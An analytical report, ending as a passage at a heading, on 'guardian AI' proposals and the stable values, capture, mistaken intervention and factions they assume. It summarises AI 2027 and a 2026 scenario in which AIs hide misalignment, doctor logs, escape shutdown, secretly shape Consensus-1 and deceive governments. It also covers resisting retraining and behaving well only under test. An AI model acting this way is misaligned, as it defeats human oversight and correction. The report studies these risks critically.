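# Who guards the guardian? Reliability assumptions behind benevolent AI overseers

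## What a guardian AI is and what it must be trusted with

A guardian AI is an AI system with the standing power to detect and stop dangerous AI systems, technologies or people on behalf of humanity. "Standing" means that the guardian watches continuously, decides for itself what counts as a danger, and acts without asking permission each time. The idea comes from hopeful thinking about the long-term future. If a careless laboratory or a small malicious group could one day build an AI or a virus able to kill most of humanity, a good future needs something that stops every such attempt, for as long as attempts remain possible. A powerful, well-meaning AI seems fast enough to do this, while human police and regulators seem too slow. Guardians of this sort appear in published scenarios, essays, stories and worldbuilding entries (detailed sketches of an imagined future society). In this report,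 a "depiction" is any such work that shows a guardian AI in action.

Companies already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, on a much smaller scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the usual arrangement. Human oversight is expensive, so a developer hands part of it to a second, cheaper AI, which works as a "judge" during training and as a "monitor" once the product is in use. This overseer can check far more material than people could, but it is less accurate than more expensive oversight and typically weaker than the system it oversees. A monitor that stops a chatbot from giving out bomb recipes has authority only over that chatbot, and the company that runs it can retrain it or switch it off. A guardian AI has authority over systems whose owners never agreed to it, and it has to be stronger than those systems.

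*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, includes a design somewhat nearer to a guardian. A non-agentic AI, meaning one that makes predictions but pursues no goals through actions of its own, checks what an AI agent proposes to do and blocks the action if necessary. Even so, the block covers only the agent that someone has attached it to. An AI that merely advises is further off again. It may tell an inspector that a laboratory looks dangerous, but the inspector decides whether to go in, and can decide that the AI is wrong. (An inspector who always follows the advice has a guardian AI in all but name.)

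The same agenda cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control systems), which holds that a controller needs at least as wide a range of responses as the thing it controls has behaviors. This is roughly why guardian designs call for so much power, since a system that has to contain the most capable AI in the world must be at least as capable.

The question of who contains the guardian is old. "Who will guard the guards themselves?" comes from the sixth satire of the Roman poet Juvenal, in which friends tell a husband to lock up his wife and the poet answers that she will begin her affairs with the guards. Plato had raised the question some five centuries earlier. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, recalls that one of Plato's speakers, Glaucon, thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Plato was less trusting. In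 *Republic*, he has Socrates propose testing future guardians from childhood to see whether persuasion, pain, pleasure or fear can shake their conviction that they must do what is best for the state. Socrates would also deny them all but the most necessary private property, for fear that they will turn on the citizens, as badly bred watchdogs turn on sheep, and become "savage masters".

### The four assumptions

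Anyone who hands the world's safety to a guardian AI assumes four things about it.

1. Stable values. What the guardian aims at, and how it reads those aims, stay sound for as long as it holds power, which may mean centuries. The failure is value drift, a change in the aims or in their reading that nobody chose. For example, a guardian with orders to protect human life comes, after two hundred years, to treat mountaineering as an attack on it.
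2. Immunity to capture or theft. No person, group or other AI gains control of the guardian or bends it to a private purpose, at its making or later. For example, an engineer hides a password in the guardian, and thirty years on his political party uses it to disarm the opposition.
3. No mistaken interventions. The guardian never acts against something that was not in fact a threat. For example, it destroys a vaccine laboratory that it took for a weapons plant.
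4. No internal factions. No copy, branch or component of the guardian pursues aims at odds with the rest. For example, the copies in Asia and the copies in Europe reach opposite rulings on a new technology, and each side starts treating the other as a rogue AI.

These can fail together. If one copy's values drift while the others' stay the same, that copy becomes a faction. A thief who takes over a single branch also creates a faction.

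A guardian that never acts meets the requirement of no mistaken interventions, so the requirement is meaningful only if missed threats also count. A missed threat is a real threat that the guardian fails to act against, such as a weapons plant it mistakes for a vaccine laboratory. Because a guardian works from imperfect evidence, it needs some threshold of suspicion for acting. Lowering that threshold lets fewer weapons plants through but destroys more vaccine laboratories, and raising it does the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. If a single missed threat could end humanity, the guardian's makers have a strong reason to set the threshold low, and they will accept many mistaken interventions to avoid that threat.

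### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) gave the clearest early specification of a guardian AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He wanted to delay the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world faster than anyone can follow. He wanted it to happen eventually, once people had worked out how to make it go well.

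Goertzel's argument for an AI Nanny has five premises. First, nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. Second, as technology advances, people need less intelligence and less money to do great damage. Third, people also become less able to monitor it all themselves. Fourth, a Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable. He therefore proposes a machine that looks after humanity for a time, as a nanny minds children, and then goes away. His journal article on the idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a version that holds off the Singularity forever.

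Goertzel describes the Nanny's intelligence as only somewhat above the human level, though by "somewhat" he means "as far above humans as humans are above apes". The rest of the specification lists equipment and built-in goals, and every main item depends on at least one of the four assumptions.

| Component of the AI Nanny | Assumption it relies on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence somewhat above the human level | No mistaken interventions | The Nanny has to judge inventions that people do not fully understand |
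| Worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world | Immunity to capture; no mistaken interventions | Whoever controls the Nanny can watch everybody, and nearly everything it sees is harmless |
| Control of robots, robot factories, self-driving cars and building systems | No internal factions; immunity to capture | A vast number of machines must go on acting as one, and a thief would gain an army |
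| Strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence | Stable values | The inhibitions must themselves hold for two centuries |
| Mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals | No mistaken interventions | The Nanny alone decides which technologies those are |
| Strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance | No mistaken interventions; stable values | The Nanny has to forecast public opinion, and to keep caring about the forecast |
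| Handover of power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Stable values; immunity to capture | The Nanny must still be willing to leave, and whoever shapes its successor inherits its position |

The mandate also includes helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which goes well beyond policing and gives the Nanny many more goals to misinterpret.

Goertzel considers the objection that the Nanny might abandon its original goals and make itself a dictator. He replies that the saying "power corrupts" is about human psychology, and that a system designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to replace them with selfish ones. That seems a fair reply to the fear of greed, but the Nanny's values could drift without greed. The Nanny would have to interpret words like "threat" and "scarcity" in a world its designers never saw, and over two centuries their meaning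 could change a great deal even if it interpreted them honestly. Goertzel partly grants this. He gives the Nanny a further mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals, but admits that it might misread that mandate too. He calls the problem a tough one "without a perfect solution".

He considers the suspicion that the developers would secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He thinks they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected such an override might kidnap and torture them for the password. But leaving out the override would barely protect them, because kidnappers act on suspicion. His other suggestion, that an open, international and democratic project should build the Nanny, does more to lower the odds of capture by its developers.

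Goertzel also considers the possibility that someone might invent a machine smarter than the Nanny before it notices. In reply, he asks the reader to picture a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. He treats the Nanny as one mind throughout, so he does not discuss internal factions. This matters for his reply to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that the argument applies to an AI competing with rivals of roughly equal strength, which the Nanny would not have. However, if the Nanny's own parts came into conflict, they would be rivals of this kind to each other.

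The most damaging reply to Goertzel disputes his premise that a Nanny is easier to build than a "friendly" AI. That term comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and means a vastly superhuman AI that stays friendly to human beings however much it rewrites itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, argued in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AI. If they are right, the Nanny would gain us very little time, because people would have to do nearly all the hard work before switching it on.

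Goertzel had already rejected a stronger version of the objection, that a Nanny is harder to build than a friendly AI, as wholly implausible. He argued that keeping goals fixed through radical self-modification raises hard philosophical and engineering problems, which the Nanny avoids by not modifying itself radically. He has a point, but this solves only one of the problems. Somebody still has to state the goals so that the system does what its makers meant, and check that it has those goals before it takes charge of the world's robots. If either step fails, the Nanny is dangerous even if it never becomes more intelligent.

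### Failure and repair

A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down the whole system because nothing else can do its work. Guardians tend to become one by doing their job well. Goertzel's Nanny has to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its goals, including any second AI strong enough to restrain it, so there would be no backup if the Nanny went wrong.

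Running many guardians side by side helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Engineers call it a common-cause failure (or common-mode failure) when supposedly independent parts fail together because they share a flaw, and AI systems are unusually prone to this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the stealth to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of them. That argument assumes that oversight of AI works at least as well as oversight of human employees. One reason to doubt this is that many running instances of a model share the same weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, and so can share its faults. A guardian made of identical copies has this weakness. Making the copies different would reduce it but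 would also make factions more likely.

The review also describes a circular dependence that arises when AI systems help to write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI. An attack or a fault can then reach the overseer through the systems it oversees. Likewise, if a guardian helped to build its own inspectors, an attack or a fault could reach them through the guardian.

If any of the assumptions fails, a society falls back on correctability, which means that someone other than the guardian can find a fault in it and fix it. Correctability conflicts with security. To repair a guardian, people need some form of access, such as a key, a shutdown command or a procedure for rewriting its goals. A thief or a would-be dictator can use the same access by stealing the key or threatening whoever holds it. Sealing off all access prevents anyone from capturing the guardian after its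 launch, but it also prevents repairs. If the builders have already written their own private purposes into the guardian, perfect security protects those purposes from everyone else. The result is lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a ruler, has become extremely hard to change.

Repair also requires somebody to notice the fault. Goertzel's analogy of a room of chimpanzees suggests that the Nanny could supervise people, but also that people would struggle to supervise the Nanny. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* finds that even AI systems far less capable than a Nanny can be hard to supervise, because they can produce more output than people can realistically review and can have narrow superhuman skills that a reviewer struggles to follow.

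Goertzel himself raises the possibility that someone sees a fatal flaw in the whole approach shortly after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake. His entire reply is "Oops." The mandate to be open-minded does not ensure that the Nanny can be corrected, because the Nanny still judges whether its critics are right, and if its judgement is faulty it may well dismiss a sound complaint. The handover date offers more protection, since it would limit a mistake to 200 years, provided that the Nanny still honours the date and people do not extend it. People might extend it, because Goertzel writes that if the hard problems remain unsolved by then, one obvious possibility is to launch the Nanny again for a couple of hundred years more.

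## Guardians in published scenarios of life after advanced AI

Goertzel describes his AI Nanny as a list of parts and goals. A published scenario places its guardian in a particular world, so the writer must decide how the guardian came to power, what it does there and who, if anyone, could stop it. Some writers argue for one of the four assumptions by describing a mechanism that would make it true. Others only mention the worry or leave it out. An omission proves little by itself, since no story can cover everything, but it matters more when the plot depends on what was omitted.

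### Core Central and its watchdog

In 2022 seven researchers at the University of Cambridge shared second prize in the *Worldbuilding competition*, a contest for hopeful visions of 2045 whose rules excluded dystopias. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, ran the contest. An AI called Core Central oversees the team's imagined world, Meraki. The outline below comes mostly from *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the team's two research centres.

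In Meraki, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, has existed for five years. Core Central runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It directs continental and regional cores, as well as specialised cores for fields like health and education. Team member John Burden told CSER that the regional cores collect information and assign tasks, while the specialised cores work out how to do them. People seldom deal with the cores directly. They usually meet "avatars", friendly and often humanoid machines that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats and stay in near-constant contact with the cores.

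Core Central spends most of its time on administration, but it counts as a guardian because the whole design relies on there being no second AGI. Burden and his colleague Henry Shevlin spoke for the team on the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, a podcast about the winning entries. They said that ordinary chatbots and image recognition would stay available to everyone but AGI would not, and that technology companies would want to know why they couldn't build their own. They suggested handling this with "proper outreach", which would not stop a company that had the chips and was determined to go ahead. Somebody in Meraki must be able to stop such a company, presumably Core Central, but the pair did not describe it ever doing so.

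The team thought hardest about internal factions because its design makes them more likely. A signal through optical fibre takes about a twelfth of a second to travel from Marie Byrd Land to London, which is a very long delay for a highly intelligent machine, so the cores have to make many decisions on their own. The team took the idea from the octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms. The podcast's host, Guillaume Riesen, brought up alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand seems to act against their wishes, and his guests agreed that a core could go rogue in a similar way.

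Their remedy is a watchdog, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a United Nations agency founded by an AI system and staffed by about 10,000 humans. Its Alignment Corroboration Officers, some human and some avatars, make sure that Core Central takes account of many cultures' values. The agency also monitors the lesser cores to see that they stay aligned and in contact. Riesen asked what would happen to a core that had gone wrong, and was told that Core Central would probably treat it like a cancer and remove it.

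Having Core Central remove faulty cores works if the fault lies in another core. If Core Central's own values had drifted, it would treat the healthy cores as faulty. The avatars on the watchdog's staff are little help, since they take instructions from the cores they inspect. The same circular dependence arises when an AI helps to write its own monitoring software. The 10,000 humans are a better safeguard, provided that they can follow what the cores are doing and that somebody acts on their findings, but Core Central is the only one mentioned as removing faulty cores.

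The team said the watchdog can keep a well-aligned system on course but cannot supply the initial alignment, because a system with any goal has a reason to stop people from changing it. CSER attributes that initial alignment to a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s onwards, which is more a hope about funding than a technical argument.

The Future of Life Institute's interview includes an unusually frank discussion of value drift. Riesen imagined a core that developed a harmless new wish to compose the most beautiful music, and asked whether the system would squash it. His guests acknowledged that very large, almost monolithic systems tend to become static, and wondered whether such a core could be given a new role, such as moving from education to gardening. They left open how anyone could be sure that a core that had drifted from education to gardening would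 not then drift to murder.

The musical core is also the closest the team came to describing a mistaken intervention, though nobody called it that. A guardian has the same threshold problem with its own cores as it has with laboratories, since a system that cuts out every core with an unexpected interest will destroy harmless ones. The guests thought Core Central would perhaps have no real objection to destroying part of itself, because its makers gave it values about human survival and none about its own.

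The team proposed countering drift with "intent analysis", which means finding out what an AI plans to do before it does it. They illustrated the need for it with a story in which a company builds an AI to remove unlicensed music from the internet. The AI realises that people also remember a lot of unlicensed music, and it deletes decades of songs from human memory. Its goal of protecting musicians' income sounds respectable, so an inspector would have to see the planned steps to know that something was badly wrong. This is why intent analysis covers the plan as well as the goal.

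If intent analysis worked, it would be a strong safeguard against both drift and mistaken interventions, because someone could read the plan for a raid before it happened. The guests listed ways it might fail. An AI might deceive itself about its own intentions. It might also behave well until it was sure nobody was testing it, and to catch that, the examiners would have to fool something that may be smarter than they are. The guests also conceded that the technical details do not exist yet, so the argument that intent analysis would keep an AI's values stable depends on technology that still has to be invented.

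The scenario has only one AGI because the guests worried that two well-meaning AGIs with slightly different preferences could fall into large disagreements, as countries sometimes go to war over their differences, and that humanity would be caught in a power struggle over who could help it best. This fear is reasonable, but it also applies to the cores. They have different jobs, see different information and have a good deal of autonomy, so a health core and an economy core would presumably disagree about something every day. Constant communication and Core Central's power to overrule the cores keep the peace. That may be enough as long as Core Central is stronger than any alliance of cores, but the team gave no reason to expect that it would be.

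Capture gets the least attention. The guests acknowledged that centralisation could open the way to totalitarianism, and hoped that the AI would keep the worst of humanity in check while humanity kept the AI in check. Their world has seen political leaks of personal data. By 2043 every government has built the core system into its administration, largely because countries that stayed out watched their neighbours prosper. One of the guests was still unsure how he felt about that pressure. By the end of the timeline the world is about to vote on a single government. No thief or dictator ever tries to take over Core Central. Its location on unclaimed land keeps it out of any state's territory, but also leaves no state with a duty to defend it.

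A few people in Meraki hold out for independent local AIs, which are less intelligent than the cores. The team treated these holdouts mainly as a source of discontent, and called the matter almost "a problem for further down the road". But if the cores all came to share a fault, the local AIs might be the only ones left that could detect it, even if they could do nothing about it.

### Consensus-1, a guardian with several makers

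AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a forecast in story form. Three AIs design its guardian, and two of them would have killed or disempowered humanity if that had seemed the better option.

The story begins in 2027 with three American companies in a close race and a Chinese one some months behind. The leading American model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of its makers, and it tries to hide this. Because it expects to be shut down, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's best AI, Deep-1, which is also misaligned and soon becomes Deep-2. The American government orders Agent-4 and a rival model, the well-aligned Elara-3, to examine each other. Agent-4 has already doctored its own logs, so the human experts reach no firm conclusion, but the President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway.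 It escapes, spreads its weights across the internet, and offers its services to governments around the world, more than a dozen of which begin to use it. By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have many drones and missiles and the beginnings of some biological weapons. They put their chance of taking over the world at 10 percent and decide they would rather make a deal.

The deal gives half of space to Deep-2 and a quarter to Agent-4, while Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Any of the three might later become strong enough to cheat, so they agree to design a more powerful AI, Consensus-1, that will hold all of them to the deal. It will also enforce a treaty on AI arms control, which is the only part of the deal that most governments know about. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host countries about the treaty and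 not the division of space.

Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories must first produce new chips that can run nothing else. The AIs expect this to take nearly a year. For the first few months, people enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, cutting the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model, and using stifling surveillance to find hidden datacentres and laboratories. Auditors then get tamper-resistant devices that show whether a server is training AI, and the limits on connections between chips end. The new chips start to arrive in the spring of 2028. By the end of that year, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

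At this point Consensus-1's designers are fairly certain that they have built the bargain into its goals, but "not entirely confident", since alignment is difficult even for them. The story then skips ahead decades. Consensus-1 has worked, and it serves as an impartial arbiter while the two misaligned AIs leave for the stars.

Those decades of good service are no evidence that such a machine would last. The writer says in a note that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war, and that he followed the branch in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, found the run of events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's strategy exercises. The story includes the possibility that even superhuman designers might doubt their own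 work, but not what they could do if the doubt turned out to be justified. A contract for half of space is also open to interpretation, since it could mean half of the stars, half of the matter, or half of what a ship can still reach. Consensus-1 could come to read the terms differently from its designers without anyone tampering with it.

This scenario is most instructive about capture, because the designers bend the guardian to a private purpose before it is switched on. Most governments believe they are getting an arms inspector, but Consensus-1 also executes a private property deal that gives away three-quarters of space and the Chinese leadership's hold on power. According to the AI Futures Project's commentary, the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, while many world leaders trust it wrongly because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, because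 the AIs can easily trick them, and because the main alternative is war. Consensus-1 betrays these leaders by working as its makers intended, so greater reliability would only have made the leaders' position worse.

The designers' trust in one another can't be taken for granted, though. Each of the three has to believe that the other two have hidden nothing in the design, yet one of them arranged its own theft and doctored its own records only weeks before the negotiations. From the outside, a secret clause favouring Agent-4 would look much like the secret clause that all three put in together.

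The name and the idea come from an earlier forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Both of its endings include a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1.

In the more hopeful ending, the leading American company slows down, permanently shuts down Agent-4 and builds safer successors. In July 2028 the Chinese model DeepCent-2 secretly admits to the American Safer-4 that it is misaligned and proposes splitting the resources in space. The two write a decoy treaty for the public. They also design Consensus-1, an AI whose first duty is to enforce the real terms, regardless of later orders or attempts to retrain it. New chips will run only this AI. The two sides need not replace every old chip, because once a large majority of chips run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other side would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. By October the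 new chips are a significant minority of the total and the treaty is holding.

The civil war argument is the strongest case in any of these depictions that a guardian could not be captured later. A thief who copied the program would have few chips to run an altered version on, and the program would refuse a president's order to cheat. But an AI that puts its duty above accepting retraining would also resist having its mistakes corrected. If the designers had defined a term badly, or if the humans of 2060 found the treaty monstrous, they would face the same civil war as an aggressor when they tried to change it.

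In the other ending, the American company keeps racing. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, whose mission is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Consensus-1 is a compromise between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterparts, and none of the parties represents humans. By the end, humans survive only as genomes and brain scans in a memory bank, though there are also some engineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves.

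Consensus-1 never malfunctions in the two endings or the later scenario. Humanity's fate depends on whether one of its designers wanted humanity to live. That is a sensible concern, but the forecasts focus almost entirely on who writes the guardian's goals and cover very little of how the guardian might fail afterwards.

Neither forecast shows a guardian intervening by mistake. Enforcing a speed limit on AI development requires constant judgement, because a university training a large weather model may look much the same to an inspector as a laboratory training a rival to Consensus-1. Over the decades, the guardian would surely stop the wrong project at some point, but neither forecast describes a way for the university to appeal.

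"AI 2027" also leaves out internal factions, which is more surprising because its hopeful ending shows that copies of an AI can diverge. In that ending, the company cuts half a million copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, and later questions isolated earlier versions of the model one at a time. The versions can no longer agree on a story, and people catch them because their lies contradict one another. Consensus-1 will have to arbitrate across interstellar distances, where a question takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, a far longer delay than those that worried the makers of Core Central.

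In the scenario, China gathers its AI work into one secure zone, and the company there installs internal checks and failsafes because of the added risk of a single point of failure. The treaty AI is supposed to run on most of the world's chips, but the scenario's account of the deal includes no comparable failsafe for it.

The 2026 scenario compares Consensus-1 to a government. People who fear that their neighbours will steal from them submit to a stronger power that enforces the law. The comparison explains why the AIs want a guardian, but people have also voted governments out, split them up and overthrown them, and those were often the only remedies for a bad one. Its writer tried ending one draft without Consensus-1 and having it protect the interests of many nations in another, but both versions ran into problems. He could not tell whether this reflected a fact about the world or the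 limits of his own imagination, and it seems wise to leave that question open.

### The Aegis, or infrastructure that polices

*A Protopian Vision for the Age of Intelligence* is an essay about a future that is better than the present but not perfect, which the futurist Kevin Kelly called "protopia". It begins by assuming away most of the difficulty. It assumes that the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) has a solution, and that superintelligence is not conscious and has no human-like desires. It also assumes that there is no monopoly, because open-source models, corporate AIs and personal assistants are everywhere, "preventing a single point of control or failure".

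In the story, machines take over most work in the 2030s and 2040s, and the economy collapses for lack of customers. By the 2050s, every citizen receives a share of what the machines produce, and a decentralised network of superintelligent systems, the Aegis, runs the climate, food, energy, logistics and medical research. It models the effects of policies and leaves the decisions to people. In the late 21st century, some people begin to merge with machines and soon surpass everyone else. The Aegis determines that the two groups can't share a planet without harm to one of them. Early in the next century, it proposes the Exodus Accord, under which the Enhanced will leave for space and the unenhanced "Baselines" will keep the Earth.

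The Accord sets rules for those who stay on Earth. Medical treatment may restore a person's mind but not speed it up, so treating Parkinson's disease is legal but making working memory faster is not. Nobody may keep their brain permanently connected to the cloud or do any thinking outside the skull. Public life must go at the pace of human conversation. Anyone who wants more than the rules allow can leave by ship. To manage the separation, the Aegis divides itself into the Aegis Shard, which stays on Earth and enforces the Accord, and the Aegis Prime, which goes into space with the Enhanced.

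At this point the "hyper-competent utility" of the earlier chapters has become a police force with jurisdiction over people's minds, a change the essay never mentions. Plenty of other AIs still exist, but the essay gives none of them the job of enforcing the Accord if the Shard stops, or of overruling the Shard if it goes too far. The Shard is therefore a single point of failure in the constitution of the Aegis world, despite the variety of AI assistants on the market.

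The rules would also produce mistakes at a steady rate. A woman's Parkinson's treatment might leave her thinking slightly faster than she did at thirty. The Shard would have to decide whether the doctor had repaired or enhanced her, and if it decided wrongly, she may lose the treatment or her home planet. It would also have to monitor what passes in and out of people's skulls to find those who think outside them. The essay describes no disputed case and no court of appeal.

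The essay's treatment of values includes an argument that could count against its own guardian, the Aegis. Before the Accord, the Enhanced treat the Baselines kindly, but however altruistic they are, the gap in understanding turns them into guardians with wards, or zookeepers with animals, and erodes the Baselines' autonomy. One might expect the Aegis to have the same effect, since it is at least as far above the Baselines. The essay exempts it on the ground that its designers built it to nurture humanity, while the Enhanced still have human consciousness and the traits that come with it. Goertzel made a similar reply when critics feared that power would corrupt his Nanny. That reply addresses vanity and ambition, but the harm in the essay came from the gap in understanding, which the Aegis has too. A reader who writes the newsletter *Import AI* also questioned the exemption, asking how anyone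 could be so confident that a superintelligence would not become conscious.

The essay spends three sentences on its boldest step, dividing the Aegis into the Shard and the Prime. Until then the Aegis had one job. Afterwards the Shard serves people who have stayed as they are, while the Prime travels with beings whose motives become ever harder for Earth to understand, so the two will see different things. If after three centuries some Baselines asked the Prime for help against the Shard, and the Prime thought they had a point, the guardian would have two factions without anyone having rebelled, with the Enhanced behind the Prime and Earth behind the Shard.

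A person who can't stand the Accord may leave Earth and its rules by ship, but cannot escape the Aegis, which is also present at the destination.

### Freedom to leave and the power behind it

Other hopeful scenarios are meant to work without a guardian like Core Central or Aegis. In a liberal pluralist future, many communities live by their own ideas of a good life, and nobody may impose a utopia on the rest, not even a superintelligent AI confident that its values are right. The main protection is the right to leave, since a community that mistreats its members will lose them.

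But suppose a community with a superintelligent AI refuses to let its members leave. The members can't force their way out, and neighbouring communities may be too weak to help. Protecting their right to leave requires a higher authority that is stronger than anyone it might face. Even in a world where people can leave everything else, nobody can be allowed to opt out of this authority, because the communities most eager to do so would be the ones that wanted to trap their members. The authority is therefore a guardian with a narrower role, and if an AI fills that role, all four assumptions apply again.

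Liberal societies have always had an enforcer, the state, and have mostly judged it worth having. A person can leave a church or a marriage, and can call the police if somebody tries to stop them. The police have much the same abilities as everyone else, so journalists, judges and voters can often tell when they have gone wrong. An enforcer strong enough to overrule a superintelligence would be far harder to check.

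The enforcer's job would also tend to grow beyond guaranteeing that anyone can leave. A community might create digital minds that never want to leave, no matter how badly their lives go, and the right to leave would not protect them. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to control what kinds of mind anyone may create, which means inspecting every community's laboratories and deciding which minds are acceptable.

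An enforcer against coercion will sometimes intervene wrongly. Courts today disagree about when religious schooling, family discipline or the shunning of former members becomes coercion, and greater intelligence does not obviously settle such questions, because the disagreement is partly about values. An enforcer could break into a harmless monastery whose monks are content, or it could take the abbot's word that they are and leave prisoners inside.

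Lock-in is another problem, because a rule that forbids anyone from imposing permanent rules is itself permanent. One answer is to let people amend it like a constitution, but only with very broad agreement. The drawback, as with any access for repairs, is that whoever can assemble or fake that agreement can rewrite the enforcer's orders.

Whether people could manage without any enforcer depends a good deal on whether attack or defence becomes easier. If technology makes it easy to protect oneself, and everyone is rich enough that conquest isn't worth the trouble, communities may be able to live side by side with little supervision. If a small group can still kill millions with a virus, there will again be pressure for a central power. Easy defence would not fully solve the problem of exit, though, because defences that keep out conquerors also keep out anyone trying to rescue people who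 are not allowed to leave.

### The four assumptions compared

In the table, "argued for" means only that the writer offers some mechanism, however speculative. Writers focus mostly on the guardian's values and who controls it. They address mistaken intervention least well, since none of them offers a mechanism to prevent it and the guardians that do the most policing never make an error.

| Depiction | Stable values | Immunity to capture or theft | No mistaken interventions | No internal factions |
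|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Central | Argued for: intent analysis, though nobody has invented it | Mentioned: totalitarianism and data leaks | Mentioned: a harmless core that takes up music | Argued for: a watchdog, and removal of rogue cores |
| Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* | Mentioned: its duty outranks retraining, with nothing on drift from within | Argued for after launch: locked chips; its designers capture it at its making | Silent | Silent |
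| Consensus-1 in the 2026 scenario | Mentioned: its designers are not entirely confident | Mentioned: its designers build in a secret deal | Silent | Silent |
| The Aegis | Mentioned: alignment is a starting assumption | Argued for: many other AIs exist, though none can overrule it | Silent | Silent, although it splits in two |
| Pluralist futures with a right of exit | Mentioned: the framework may become a lock-in | Mentioned: strong AIs or groups may block the exits | Mentioned: protecting people shades into imposing values | Silent |

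## Guardians in fiction, and how often they are shown making a mistake

Fiction seems a better place to look for a guardian's mistakes than hopeful scenarios, because novelists and film-makers need things to go wrong. Six well-known works, published between 1947 and 2000, put a guardian of some kind in charge. The questions for each are whether the guardian makes a mistake, who notices, and whether anybody can undo it.

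A guardian can go wrong by misjudging the world, which is a factual error, or by seeing the world correctly but pursuing something its makers would never have wanted, which is a bad aim. Guardians in fiction often have bad aims but make surprisingly few factual errors.

### Robot police and robot servants

In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), an alien called Klaatu lands in Washington with a robot, Gort. At the end, he explains that the other planets have handed their security to a race of robots like Gort, which patrol space and automatically attack any aggressor. The robots have absolute power in matters of aggression, and "This power cannot be revoked" (as quoted on IMDb). Earth can join the arrangement, or carry its violence into space and be destroyed.

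The clearest mistaken intervention in the film is by a nervous soldier, who shoots Klaatu when he takes out a small device, a present for the President. Gort disintegrates the soldiers' weapons until Klaatu tells it to stop. Later the army kills Klaatu in the street, and Gort vaporises two guards, according to the synopsis in Washington State University's *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. Those guards had not shot Klaatu, so killing them may well be a mistaken intervention too, but nobody in the film treats it as one.

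Klaatu's speech also conflicts with the plot. Helen Benson, an ordinary woman from Washington, stops Gort with three words that Klaatu taught her. Stopping one robot does not end the whole arrangement, but a short spoken command is a surprisingly simple control for a police force that supposedly nobody can overrule, and a thief could learn it as easily as she did.

The 2008 remake comes closer to showing a guardian's mistake. Klaatu now arrives to save the Earth from humanity, and Gort dissolves into billions of tiny machines that eat tanks, roads and office buildings. According to Scientific American's *Reel Life*, Klaatu then comes to believe that people deserve a second chance. He can act on his change of mind because he still has a say in what happens, whereas under the rules of the 1951 film the robots would have carried on.

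The characters in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which Astounding Science Fiction published in July 1947, get no second chance. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They offer free trials, take over the businesses, and tell Underhill, who sells robots, that driving is too dangerous for human beings. Their warning is reasonable, since he has just driven into cross traffic. Soon they forbid anything that might hurt anyone, and they operate on the brains of people who object.

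The humanoids rarely get a fact wrong, but their aim is flawed, and their inventor, Sledge, is the first to see this. His discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built machines that no human could exploit. He succeeded, so he can't alter them either. All the humanoids are controlled by "one great brain" on a distant planet, which rules out internal factions but gives Sledge a single target. He and Underhill attack it and fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who comes back with no memory of his former life and says he is happy.

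Williamson had already described the conflict between security and correctability in 1947. His character Sledge protects his machines against capture so thoroughly that nobody can fix any other problem with them afterwards.

### Colossus and its Soviet counterpart

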